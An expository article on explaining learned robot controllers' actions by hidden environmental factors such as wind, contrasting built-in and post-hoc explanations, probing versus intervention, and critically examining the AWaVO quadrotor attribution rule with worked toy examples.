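# Explaining a learned controller's actions by hidden environmental factors: built-in and after-the-fact methods, and how they are tested

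## What it means to explain a control action by a hidden factor

Many robots now run on learned controllers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts itself to get as much reward as it can. The result is a *control policy*, a function (almost always a neural network) that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. The policy outputs only the commands, with no reasons for them, so when a drone suddenly leans left, an engineer cannot tell from the four motor speeds whether the cause is a gust, an obstacle or a faulty sensor.

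Research on explainable reinforcement learning tries to give reasons for a learned controller's actions. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) gives a typical motivating case in which a self-driving car brakes hard and somebody has to find out whether an animal on the road or a broken sensor caused it. Explanations of a robot's actions often cite external factors like these, such as wind, a push, slippery ground, a heavy load or an obstacle. The robot measures some of these factors, but others are never inputs to its policy. If wind is not an input, "it leaned because of the wind" is an odd claim, since it explains a command by a quantity that the policy never received.

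### The policy and what its sensors miss

In its simplest form, a policy is a learned function π that maps an observation o to an action a, written a = π(o). For a four-motor drone, o might contain position, velocity and tilt, and a might contain the four motor speeds.

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ): the possible states of the world, the possible actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, that gives later rewards less weight. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action,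 not on anything earlier.

A robot rarely receives the whole state, so its control problem is usually a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The missing part contains *latent factors*, which are properties of the environment that affect the right action but that the policy does not receive directly. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes a single policy that flies many kinds of quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The simulated state includes a random external force that represents disturbances such as wind. The observation contains position, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and the previous action, but not this force.

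A policy cannot infer the wind from a single observation of position, velocity and tilt. Suppose a drone is motionless at a five-degree tilt. In calm air it is about to slide sideways, accelerating at roughly 0.86 metres per second squared, and should level out. In a steady crosswind the same tilt may be holding it in place, in which case it should stay tilted. The observation is identical in both cases, but a second later only the drone in calm air will have moved. Because the information about the wind lies in how the drone responded to earlier commands, a policy that has to cope with wind needs some access to past observations and commands.

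Designers give controllers information about hidden factors in several ways. The policy in *RoVerFly* (2025), which flies a quadrotor with a payload, receives a fixed-length history of observations and actions. This history is a practical substitute for a *belief*, the probability distribution over hidden states that an ideal observer would keep up to date. Eschmann and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries a memory of 16 numbers from one step to the next. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026), the flight policy does not observe the wind, and a separate network called an encoder infers the current condition from recent states and actions.

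*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026) makes the hidden factor most explicit. Its simulated 2.59 kg drone has no airflow sensor. Instead, a recurrent network estimates the north and east components of the mean wind from the last six seconds of motion and of the thrust and torque that the controller commanded. In level flight, on winds outside its training set, the network's error per flight was 0.40 metres per second. The flight policy receives the two estimates as ordinary inputs. The wind is thus truly hidden in *RAPTOR*, estimated in this controller, and would be measured on a drone with an airflow sensor. An explicit estimate is useful for experiments because researchers can read and overwrite it at a known place in the controller.

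### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

Surveys commonly sort explanation methods by when the explanation arises. With *intrinsic interpretability*, people can read the explanation directly from the structure that produces the action, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. With *post-hoc explanation*, a separate procedure explains a policy after training. It may produce an *attribution*, a number or ranking for how much each factor or input contributed to an action, or it may fit a surrogate model, which is a simpler copy of the policy that people can read instead. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed taxonomy beyond such rough divisions.

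The terms "interpretable" and "explainable" are not used consistently, so readers have to check how each paper defines them. Many papers use them interchangeably, as Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*. Others distinguish them, but not always in the same way. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "interpretable" for models built so that people can read them and "explainable" for black boxes with a post-hoc explanation. Krajna and colleagues define explainability as a technical understanding of how inputs connect to outputs, a definition that either kind of model could satisfy.

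Rudin prefers readable models to post-hoc explanations of black boxes. She argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be equivalent to it and could replace it. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

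Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a copy can use race even if the original does not. The same thing could happen with a drone. If gusts mostly occur near buildings, a simple copy might reproduce the drone's commands from obstacle distance alone, and so wrongly attribute the policy's responses to wind to obstacles.

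Rudin rejects the common defense that black boxes perform better, calling the trade-off between interpretability and performance a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeats that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off. The evidence in reinforcement learning is more mixed. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) turned neural policies into small programs and found that greater interpretability did not necessarily reduce performance and sometimes improved it. It also found that no class of policy had the best balance of the two on every task.

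A harder objection is that readable structure can also mislead. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) formally defends the intuition that Lipton attacks. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about why an input got its output take less computation to answer. It then proves, on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks in this sense. The result is about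 computational difficulty, so a tree with ten thousand nodes may still be no use to a person.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply directly to Rudin that inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise" and should face the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their main example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns visible weights to parts of a text. Researchers long read those weights as a list of the words that mattered. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, explain that this reading fails because the weights apply to intermediate representations, in which the network has already mixed information from different words. People treat the whole model as readable when only one part of it is. Madsen and colleagues are equally critical of post-hoc methods and see few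 success stories for either approach.

This objection applies to the wind-aware drone. Its two wind inputs are readable values in metres per second, but the policy that uses them is an ordinary network with two layers of 256 units. The policy also receives the drone's tilt, acceleration and tracking error, all of which are affected by the wind. Al Tasim and Sun claim that only the two wind inputs carry information the policy could not get otherwise. That seems too strong, because their estimator infers the wind from much the same signals. The wind estimate shows an engineer what the estimator produced, but not how the policy used it.

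Both camps aim for *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what causes the policy's actions. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people, and they want faithfulness measured by degrees because an explanation simplifies and so will fail on some inputs. For robot policies that write out a chain of reasoning before they act, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates behavioural faithfulness, which one can judge from the recorded reasoning and actions alone, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires evidence from intervening on the steps in between. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), from the built-in camp, uses a similar standard. It counts an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared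 the model for the altered states those interventions create.

### Four claims about the same wind

The claim that a policy "accounts for wind" could mean at least four things, and people readily offer evidence for one meaning as if it supported another.

1. An outsider can recover the wind from the numbers inside the policy. The test is a *decoder*, or probe: a model that learns to predict the wind from the policy's internal activations while the policy stays fixed, with its score taken on fresh data.
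2. The policy's commands go together with the wind. For this, flight logs and a statistical comparison of commands in strong and weak wind are enough.
3. Changing the wind, or the controller's estimate of it, would change the command. This needs an *intervention*: someone sets the factor, input or internal value to a chosen level and observes what happens to the action.
4. Telling a person about the wind helps that person predict or supervise the drone. Only a study with people can show this, by comparing those who get the explanation with those who don't.

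Eschmann and colleagues provide a clear example of decoding. They ran 100 new episodes (an episode is one flight from start to finish) on each of 1,000 simulated drones, and fitted a linear model from the policy's memory to the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, which varies between drones and is never given to the policy. On held-out data the model accounted for about 95% of the variance (R² of 0.949), although nobody had trained the policy to estimate the ratio. A linear model on 16 numbers has little room to memorise a thousand drones, so the information is surely in the memory. This does not show that the motor commands depend on it, because the memory might carry the ratio as a by-product of something else. Separate flights on real hardware show that the policy does compensate for changed conditions. When the experimenters rested a tool on a flying drone, it adjusted to the extra weight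 and settled without a lasting loss of height. But nobody altered the decoded ratio inside the memory to see whether the commands changed accordingly.

Work on language models has found this gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks encode linguistic properties even when their task does not need them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing the property from the network's internal representation and measuring how its behaviour changes. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which reviews this literature, this test showed that a probe's accuracy did not track how much the property mattered to the task. The same review describes an earlier safeguard, Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word is given an arbitrary label and the probe is trained on those labels as well. If the probe learns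 them about as easily as the real property, its score reflects its own ability to learn and is weak evidence about the network.

A robot's body can also store information about a hidden factor, which makes probe results harder to interpret. A drone holding its position in wind is tilted, and the tilt is an input to its controller, so a probe may find "the wind" in the network only because the network passes the tilt along. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem that a trained agent may keep task information in its internal memory or store it in the world, for instance through where it stands. Observation alone cannot distinguish the two, so one has to move the agent or alter the scene mid-episode and see whether its behaviour breaks down. A simple precaution with any probe is to try the same decoding on the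 raw sensor inputs. If that works equally well, we learn nothing specific about the policy from the probe.

The claim that an explanation helps people is the least connected to the other claims. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but they would not reflect how the system reached its answers. Conversely, a true account of a policy's sensitivity to wind could take a form that no pilot can use. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible rationalisations of an agent's behaviour can raise trust without any basis in the agent's decision process. Whether explanations of controllers help people therefore needs to be tested in human studies.

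### Conditioning and intervening

The correlational claim is about p(a | factor), the probability of an action when the factor happens to have a certain value. The causal claim is about p(a | do(factor)), the probability of that action when someone sets the factor to that value. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means replacing whatever normally determines the factor with a constant, which removes any correlation between the factor and other variables that was due to its usual causes.

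Déletang and colleagues show how much the two can differ. Their agents walk through a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type matched the side of the pill, while agent B trained on all four combinations. In test mazes where floor and pill still matched, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the experimenters moved the pill but left the floor unchanged, agent B still went to the pill with probability 0.996. Agent A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had been following the floor all along.

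With T for the arm the agent chooses, R for the side of the pill and F for the floor, the two quantities are:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

Only the last term differs. Conditioning weights each floor by how often it occurs with a left-hand pill, while intervening weights it by how often it occurs overall. Setting the floor instead of the pill confirmed the diagnosis. The floor determined agent A's choice of arm with a probability of at least 0.987, while agent B chose each arm with a probability near one half. Déletang and colleagues add that moving the pill reveals only that something is wrong. Identifying the floor as the cause can be much harder when nobody suspects it.

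Changing the actual wind changes the commands of nearly any working controller, even one that doesn't represent wind internally. The gust pushes the drone off course, and the controller corrects the resulting position error. The conventional controller that Al Tasim and Sun use as their baseline works this way. A change in commands when the wind changes is therefore little evidence that an estimate of the wind drives them. To test that, one has to change the estimate while keeping the wind the same.

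Al Tasim and Sun ran the same trained policy twice under identical replayed wind and sensor noise, once normally and once with its two wind inputs set to zero. Without the wind inputs, the average tracking error in level flight rose from 0.68 to 0.99 metres. The error was 1.32 metres with only the conventional controller, whose output the policy normally corrects. They conclude that 47.6% of the improvement over the conventional controller comes from the wind estimate, and the rest from the policy's use of motion and tracking error alone. The wind estimate's share was largest at 8 metres per second, at 65.9%, and was about 38% at both 4 and 12.

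Since only the wind inputs differed between the two runs, this is good evidence that the policy uses them. The size of the share is less certain, because a zero input represents calm air rather than unknown wind. The mean wind in training ranged from 3 to 12 metres per second, so in a wind of 12 the altered policy receives false information of a kind it seldom met in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* would rule out this kind of intervention. Al Tasim and Sun call their measure conservative, but a policy trained without any wind input would have learned to manage without one, and might well have beaten 0.99 metres. They do say clearly that they measure the signal's value to the finished policy, and that the value of training with it is a separate question.

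Attribution methods face the same choice when they "drop" an input, because a network needs some value in every slot. They can fill the slot with values that usually accompany the remaining inputs, which amounts to conditioning, or draw a value without regard to those inputs, which amounts to intervening. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that intervening is right and that the theory behind SHAP, a popular attribution package, had confused the two. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared the options on a model of loan defaults. Changing applicants' details in the order suggested by the interventional attributions lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional ones. However, interventional filling can produce combinations that never occur, such as a drone that leans hard in still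 air but stays in place.

### A drone, a wind and an obstacle

A toy controller makes these differences concrete. Let a drone's sideways command be

u = −w − 0.5·o − 0.4·w·o

where w is the strength of a wind from the left, o is 1 if there is an obstacle on the right and 0 if not, and a negative u means "move left". Wind calls for a push against it, and an obstacle calls for some extra distance. The last term applies only when both are present: being blown to the right is worse when there is something to hit.

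| | No obstacle (o = 0) | Obstacle (o = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No wind (w = 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wind (w = 1) | −1.0 | −1.9 |

With both the wind and the obstacle present, the command is −1.9. To measure how much of this is due to each factor, we can remove one at a time. Without the wind, the command is −0.5, a change of 1.4. Without the obstacle, it is −1.0, a change of 0.9. Each change correctly answers a "what if" question about this moment, but together they sum to 2.3, which is 0.4 more than the size of the whole command. The extra 0.4 is the interaction term, which is counted twice because it disappears when either factor is removed. Adding each factor separately to calm, empty air gives changes of 1.0 for the wind and 0.5 for the obstacle, which sum to only 1.5 because they leave out the interaction.

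So removing the wind would change the command by 1.4, but it would be wrong to say that the wind accounts for 1.4 of the 1.9, because that would leave only 0.5 for the obstacle, whose removal changes the command by 0.9. The formula does not determine how to divide the 0.4 that the two factors share. Any method that assigns shares adding up to the total therefore needs a rule for dividing it, and Shapley values are the best-known such rule.

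Flight logs can add a different kind of error. Suppose the drone flies half its time in open, calm air and half in a windy street lined with obstacles, so that w and o are always equal in the logs. The average command is −1.9 with wind and 0 without it, a difference of 1.9. If an experimenter instead switches the wind on and off independently of where the drone is, the command averages −1.45 with wind (half the time −1.0, half the time −1.9) and −0.25 without it, a difference of 1.2. The logged difference overstates the wind's effect by more than half because it also includes the effect of the obstacles. Even if the controller were u = −0.5·o, which has no wind term, logs from the same flights would show a leftward command of 0.5 whenever the wind blows.

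## A quadrotor in wind and among obstacles, with the explanation built into the controller

The toy drone has a close counterpart in real flights. *Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Formal Interpretability* (Wang, Qian and Boyle, 2024) presents a quadrotor controller with a built-in explanation, a number updated during flight that measures how much the external force on the drone, such as wind, influences the controller's decisions. The method is called Adaptive Wasserstein Variational Optimization (AWaVO). An earlier version appeared in *Safe Reinforcement Learning as Wasserstein Variational Inference* (Wang and Boyle, 2023), and the revised text of that paper contains the derivation and reports the flights.

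AWaVO is presented as interpretable because its training provably converges at a known rate and because each decision has a probabilistic interpretation in terms of factors like wind. Only the probabilistic interpretation could explain to an engineer why the drone leaned left. A separate program estimates the external force from onboard sensors and a depth camera detects the obstacles, so neither factor is truly hidden, and the explanation only has to show how much the wind mattered.

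### Control as a question about probability

Most reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. AWaVO instead starts from a reformulation called *control as inference*, which infers what the drone probably did, given that it flew well. This reformulation adds an unobserved variable O to every time step, equal to 1 if the action at that step was optimal and 0 if not. The designer ties the probability that O is 1 to the reward, so that actions with higher rewards are more likely to count as optimal.

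A common choice is p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)), with rewards of zero or less. Suppose a drone in a crosswind can either lean into the wind, for a reward of 0, or stay level and drift, for a reward of −2. It starts out equally likely to do either. Leaning counts as optimal with probability e⁰ = 1, and staying level with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.14. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on O = 1 makes the probability of leaning 1/1.14 ≈ 0.88 and that of staying level 0.12. This conditional distribution is a policy that favours good actions without ruling out the others.

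For a whole trajectory τ, meaning the sequence of states and actions over T steps, Wang and Boyle write

p(τ | O₁…O_T = 1) ∝ ∫ [∏ p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t)] · [p(s₁) ∏ p(a_t | s_t, θ) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)] · p(θ | D) dθ

The left-hand bracket scores how good the trajectory is, and the right-hand bracket gives the probability that the policy's choices and the drone's physics produce it. θ is the set of learned parameters, D is the training data, and p(θ | D) is how plausible the parameters are given the data. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we still have to divide by a constant to get probabilities that sum to 1.

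AWaVO solves a constrained version of this problem, in which the drone should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of certain penalties below set limits. At each update, the algorithm changes the policy to reduce the penalties if they exceed the limits by more than a small tolerance, and to earn more reward otherwise. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) had already combined constraints with inference. Its method alternates between computing an ideal distribution in closed form and moving the policy towards that distribution.

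The designer of an AWaVO controller may replace the exponential with another link between reward and optimality. Wang and Boyle prove that training converges if and only if the link meets certain conditions, chiefly that the reward rises continuously with the probability of optimality and the penalties fall as that probability rises. They consider this result an interpretation of the reward design.

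### A critic that predicts a spread of rewards

No flying robot can compute the exact distribution over trajectories, so AWaVO uses *variational inference*, which adjusts a simpler distribution, q, until it is as close as possible to the desired one. Many reinforcement learning systems have two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. AWaVO gets q from its critic. An ordinary critic outputs only the average future reward, while AWaVO's outputs a distribution, as a list of equally likely values called quantiles.

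A predicted distribution can distinguish two commands that have the same average. Suppose the critic's five quantiles are all −2 for one command, and −1, −1, −1, −1 and −6 for another. Both average −2, but the second command carries a one-in-five chance of something bad, perhaps a collision. Training adjusts the critic to narrow the gap between its predicted distribution Z(s, a) and R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′), the reward for the present step plus the discounted prediction for the next one.

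These quantiles are all amounts of reward. Gusts, a cluttered route or a badly trained actor may each widen the distribution. These causes can't be distinguished from the quantiles alone, so an attribution to wind needs a further rule.

Wang and Boyle use the critic's distribution, q(a), to approximate the likelihood of optimality, p(O | τ). The distribution over trajectories and its approximation share the terms for physics and parameters, and the derivation cancels these so that only q(a) and p(O | τ) remain to be matched. The cancellation is doubtful because the derivation takes the shared term out of the distance as if it were a constant, although the term differs from one trajectory to the next. The derivation also assumes that d(cx, cy) = c·d(x, y) because d is a metric, but metrics in general don't have this property, though straight-line distance does. The fitted distribution may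 still make a good controller, which flight tests can check directly. But the explanation of decisions depends on the fitted distribution approximating the distribution over trajectories, and the derivation doesn't establish that it does.

### Comparing distributions one slice at a time

To fit q, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives a different value depending on which distribution comes first. It also becomes infinite when one distribution gives weight to outcomes that the other rules out, so two sharp spikes are infinitely far apart whether the gap between them is a centimetre or a kilometre. AWaVO uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which treats the distributions as two piles of earth and measures the least work it takes to turn one into the other:

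W_k(μ, ν) = ( inf_γ ∫ d(x, y)^k dγ(x, y) )^{1/k}

Here γ ranges over all plans for moving the mass of μ onto ν, and d(x, y) is the distance from x to y. Two spikes a centimetre apart now have a distance of one centimetre.

In one dimension, the best plan is easy to find by sorting the samples from each distribution and matching them in order, smallest with smallest. In many dimensions, the search takes a lot of computation. The *sliced* Wasserstein distance avoids that search by projecting both distributions onto many lines, computing the one-dimensional distance on each line, and averaging the results.

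The result depends on the choice of lines. For example, one distribution might have half its weight at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), and another might have half at (0, 1) and half at (1, 0). Projected onto either axis, both have half their weight at 0 and half at 1, so their distance is zero and the axes alone can't distinguish them. Projected onto the diagonal through (0, 0) and (1, 1), the first has half its weight at 0 and half at 1.41, while the second has all of its weight at 0.71, so their distance is 0.71.

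AWaVO uses the actor network to choose the directions and replaces flat projections with curved ones, which are polynomials of degree three in the experiments. Wang and Boyle prove that the resulting distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The distance distinguishes any two different distributions if the projections together lose no information, and Wang and Boyle chose an odd degree to meet this condition.

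### A convergence rate describes training

The main theorem concerns the gap in expected reward between the best possible policy and the policies produced during training. With high probability, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is now the number of training iterations, so four times as much training halves it. The proof also gives an error of order 1/m^{H/4} for networks with H layers of m units. For AWaVO's two layers of 128 units, this error is about 0.09 times an unknown constant, and longer training doesn't reduce it. In simulation, Wang and Boyle observed average rates between 1/√T and 1/T^1.2.

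An engineer could use this theorem to decide how long to train or to notice that a training run has gone wrong, but it doesn't explain why the controller issued a particular command. The rate is the same for every state and action, with or without wind, and T stops increasing before the trained drone flies. Two policies could converge at the same rate when one relied heavily on the estimated wind and the other didn't use it. CRPO, a constrained learning algorithm and one of AWaVO's benchmarks, also has a proven convergence rate, but that doesn't make its individual actions easier to explain.

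### The attribution rule

The explanation of decisions rests on a single equation. Wang and Boyle label the external force L₀ and the obstacles L₁, and from the chain rule of probability they derive

p(τ | L_i) = p(τ | D) / p(L_i | D)

They interpret the left side as the extent to which factor L_i contributes to the decisions that make up the trajectory.

The chain rule actually gives a different result. It splits the joint probability of trajectory and factor as p(τ, L | D) = p(τ | L, D) · p(L | D), and therefore

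p(τ | L, D) = p(τ, L | D) / p(L | D) = [p(τ | D) / p(L | D)] · p(L | τ, D)

AWaVO's rule uses p(τ | D) where it should use the joint probability, and so omits p(L | τ, D), the probability of the factor given the trajectory and the data. The rule is correct only when this term equals 1, meaning that the trajectory and the data determine the factor with certainty. This may be nearly true for a strong wind, because the drone's motion reveals much about the force on it. It is false for an obstacle that the drone passes at a comfortable distance without changing course.

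The error can be large. Suppose a drone meets wind on half its flights, and leans on 80% of the windy flights and 20% of the calm ones. It then leans on half of all flights and stays level on the other half, so the rule gives each action a probability of 0.5/0.5 = 1 in wind. The correct probabilities are 0.8 for leaning and 0.2 for staying level. If only one flight in ten is windy, the drone leans on 26% of all flights and the rule returns 0.26/0.1 = 2.6, which cannot be a probability. Over all possible trajectories, the rule's values always sum to 1/p(L | D), which is more than 1 unless the factor is certain.

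The rule is even less useful for comparing wind with obstacles. The numerator p(τ | D) is the same for both, so the wind's score divided by the obstacles' score is p(L₁ | D)/p(L₀ | D), which does not depend on the trajectory. The factor that is less probable given the data gets the higher score, whatever the drone did. Neither the statement of the rule nor the account of the flights explains how to obtain p(L₀ | D).

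The numerator isn't a proper probability either, because Wang and Boyle set p(τ | D) equal to the product p(O | τ) · p(s, a | θ) · p(θ | D), without the constant that would make the values sum to 1. In the example of the two actions, leaning would get 0.5 and staying level 0.07, instead of 0.88 and 0.12.

It is also debatable whether the explanation is built in. The factors L₀ and L₁ do not appear in the equation from which the controller draws its actions, so wind can affect the actions only through the states. The controller would issue the same commands if nobody computed the ratio, so the attribution looks more like a post-hoc calculation than intrinsic interpretability.

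### Why a probability does not measure influence

Even if the rule were corrected to compute p(τ | L, D), it would give only the trajectory's probability in wind. The wind's influence depends on how that compares with the trajectory's probability in calm air. A heavy drone might fly straight with probability 0.9 in both conditions, so the score would be high even though the wind had no influence. An unusual swerve might have probability 0.01 in wind and 0.0001 in calm air. Its score would be only 0.01, even though wind makes it a hundred times more likely.

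Even the ratio of the two probabilities would measure only a correlation. Where windy places are also cluttered, the ratio would include some of the obstacles' effect in the wind's, as in the toy drone's flight logs.

The result of AWaVO's rule also depends on the units of measurement. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a trajectory has a probability density rather than a probability. A density can exceed 1, and it changes with the unit. If a drone's sideways position is equally likely to be anywhere in a 10 cm band, the density is 10 per metre, or 0.1 per centimetre. For a trajectory of 20 such positions, switching from metres to centimetres divides the density by 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰. The units would cancel in a ratio of two densities for the same trajectory, but AWaVO's rule divides a density over trajectories by the density or probability of a factor, so they remain.

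### Three flights and one point on the route

The test vehicle, a small quadrotor with a depth camera and an onboard computer, had to follow a reference trajectory. VID-Fusion, a program by Ding and colleagues (2021), estimated the external force on the drone from the camera, the motion sensors and a model of the drone's dynamics. Wang and Boyle plotted this estimate over time for each flight, with a curve labeled p(τ | L₀) below it. They discuss one point on the route, reference state 02, in detail.

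| Flight task | Wind | Dense obstacles | Score for external force at reference state 02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | about 0.20 |
| 2 | no | yes | about 0.18 |
| 3 | yes | yes | about 0.40 |

The paper interprets the value of 0.40 as a 40% "probability of being influenced by the aerodynamic effects". This reverses the meaning of p(τ | L₀), which would be the probability of the trajectory given the force. Also, almost any controller's commands change with the wind, so the probability of some influence is close to 1, and an engineer would rather know how large the influence was.

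In the same appendix, Wang and Boyle describe the number as parts of the motors' pulse width modulation signals (which encode commands in the length of electrical pulses), used either to resist the force or to cooperate with it. On this description, 0.40 would mean that 40% of the motor signal responds to the external force. That would be a real attribution and more useful than either probability, but it differs from the ratio in the attribution rule, and they give no formula that connects the two.

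The motor-signal reading has the advantage of being testable. An experimenter could replay the same stretch of flight with the estimated force set to zero, much as Al Tasim and Sun did with their drone's wind inputs, and check whether the motor signals change by about 40%. Wang and Boyle report no such test, so the curve may rise in wind simply because its calculation uses the force estimate, whether or not the motor commands depend on that estimate to the same degree.

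### Why it matters little that 0.20 and 0.18 add up to nearly 0.40

Wang and Boyle point out that the scores for wind alone and obstacles alone sum to roughly the score for both, and they take this as a way to separate the aerodynamic effects of the wind from those of the obstacles. All three scores, including the 0.18 from the flight without wind, are for L₀, the external force, so they do not divide the explanation between the wind and obstacle factors. Wang and Boyle report no curve for L₁, the obstacle factor, so a reader could not tell from the scores whether a gust or a pillar made the drone swerve.

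No wind was blowing, so the 0.18 must have another source. One likely source is the drone's own downwash, which obstacles disturb. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Distributional Representation for Trustworthy Quadrotor UAV Tracking Control* (Wang and Boyle, 2023) describes a related controller, ConsDRED-SMPC, which flew in matching wind, obstacle and combined scenarios. The project's web page lists turbulence from interactions between the rotors and the obstacles as the effect at work in the windless flights. If the same thing happened with AWaVO, the sum combines two sources of one factor, force, and it would not be surprising if they roughly add. Some of the 0.18 could also be error in the force estimator.

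The only combination missing from the experiment is a flight in calm, empty air, which would help to show whether wind and obstacles reinforce each other. If the score in such a flight were 0.10, wind would add 0.10 to it and obstacles 0.08. Adding these effects predicts 0.28 for the combined flight, so the observed 0.40 would mean that wind and obstacles strongly reinforce each other. If the score in calm, empty air were zero, the prediction would be 0.38 and the effects would be nearly additive. The published values fit both cases.

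Near-additivity wouldn't show that the attribution is right anyway. The toy drone's responses to wind and to an obstacle did not add up, so a correct explanation of its behavior has to include the interaction. Real drones may well behave this way, for instance if a policy keeps a wider margin around obstacles in rough air. Conditional probabilities need not add up either. If the wind flight and the obstacle flight had each scored 0.6, additivity would require a combined probability of 1.2, above the maximum of 1. The comparison also covers only one point on the route and gives no error range for any of the three values.

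### Performance and admitted limits

AWaVO performs well as a controller. Wang and Boyle compared it with several other algorithms on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds. AWaVO and CRPO both outperformed PaETS, a Bayesian method whose training was often unstable. CRPO matched or slightly outperformed AWaVO, notably on the simulated drone, which flew without disturbances. On the real quadrotor, AWaVO slightly outperformed PCPO, another constrained learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues call the result a reasonable trade-off between performance and interpretability. The loss in performance does look small, but there is little point in accepting it unless the interpretation is correct.

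One further experiment tests how well the method infers hidden quantities, though not in a drone. It uses the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that serves as a simplified model of the weather:

dx_i/dt = (x_{i+1} − x_{i−2}) · x_{i−1} − x_i + f

Wang and Boyle ran it with between 50 and 1,000 variables and hid about a third of them. The method's error in inferring the hidden variables stayed about the same as the system grew, and it handled 1,000 variables in under 400 seconds. This is good evidence that the method can recover hidden values, and stronger than anything in the flight tests, because the true values are known. However, it is relevant to whether an outsider can recover the wind, not to whether the wind affects the commands.

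Wang and Boyle acknowledge one main limitation, which is that they can't yet guarantee that the critic's posterior probability is trustworthy. They plan to use statistical methods to put a confidence interval on it. This seriously limits the explanation, because the attribution rule takes its numerator from that posterior. They also suggest that engineers could use the curves to learn why a drone crashed or collided. They report no study in which people tried this, so it is unknown whether the curves would help or mislead an investigator.

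### A related controller that is easier to take apart

ConsDRED-SMPC does not attribute individual decisions, but its structure would make attribution easier because an engineer can inspect the output of each part. VID-Fusion estimates the wind force. ConsDRED, a network trained by reinforcement learning, estimates the remaining disturbance, including errors in VID-Fusion's estimate and in the model of the drone. A *model predictive controller* then uses the physical model to plan the best sequence of commands over the next 20 steps, carries out only the first command, and plans again. The learned network affects the drone's commands only through its disturbance estimate.

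Wang and Boyle found that ConsDRED's tracking errors were at least 61% lower than CRPO's in simulation and at least 11% lower in real flights. They also report that its contribution in real flights rose from 6.7% to 57% when the wind from the left and right fans increased from 2.5 and 1.5 metres per second to 3.5 and 2.5. Like the shares that Al Tasim and Sun calculated for their wind inputs, these percentages describe how useful a component is over whole flights and don't explain a particular command. For ConsDRED too, Wang and Boyle call the 1/√T convergence rate an "interpretable" guarantee. The word is also in the title of the paper on an earlier tracker, QuaDUE-CCM (Wang, O'Keeffe, Qian and Boyle, 2023).

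The planner writes each command in its sequence as

u_i = Σ_{k=0}^{i−1} M_{i−k} w_k + v_i

where w_k is the estimated disturbance at step k, M sets how strongly the drone reacts to it, and v_i is the rest of the command. This looks like a ready-made explanation, with the reaction to the disturbance in one term and everything else in the other. However, for i = 0 the sum is empty, and that is the only command the drone carries out. Its value, v₀, does depend on the disturbance, because the planner takes the predicted disturbances into account when it chooses v₀, but the formula doesn't show by how much.

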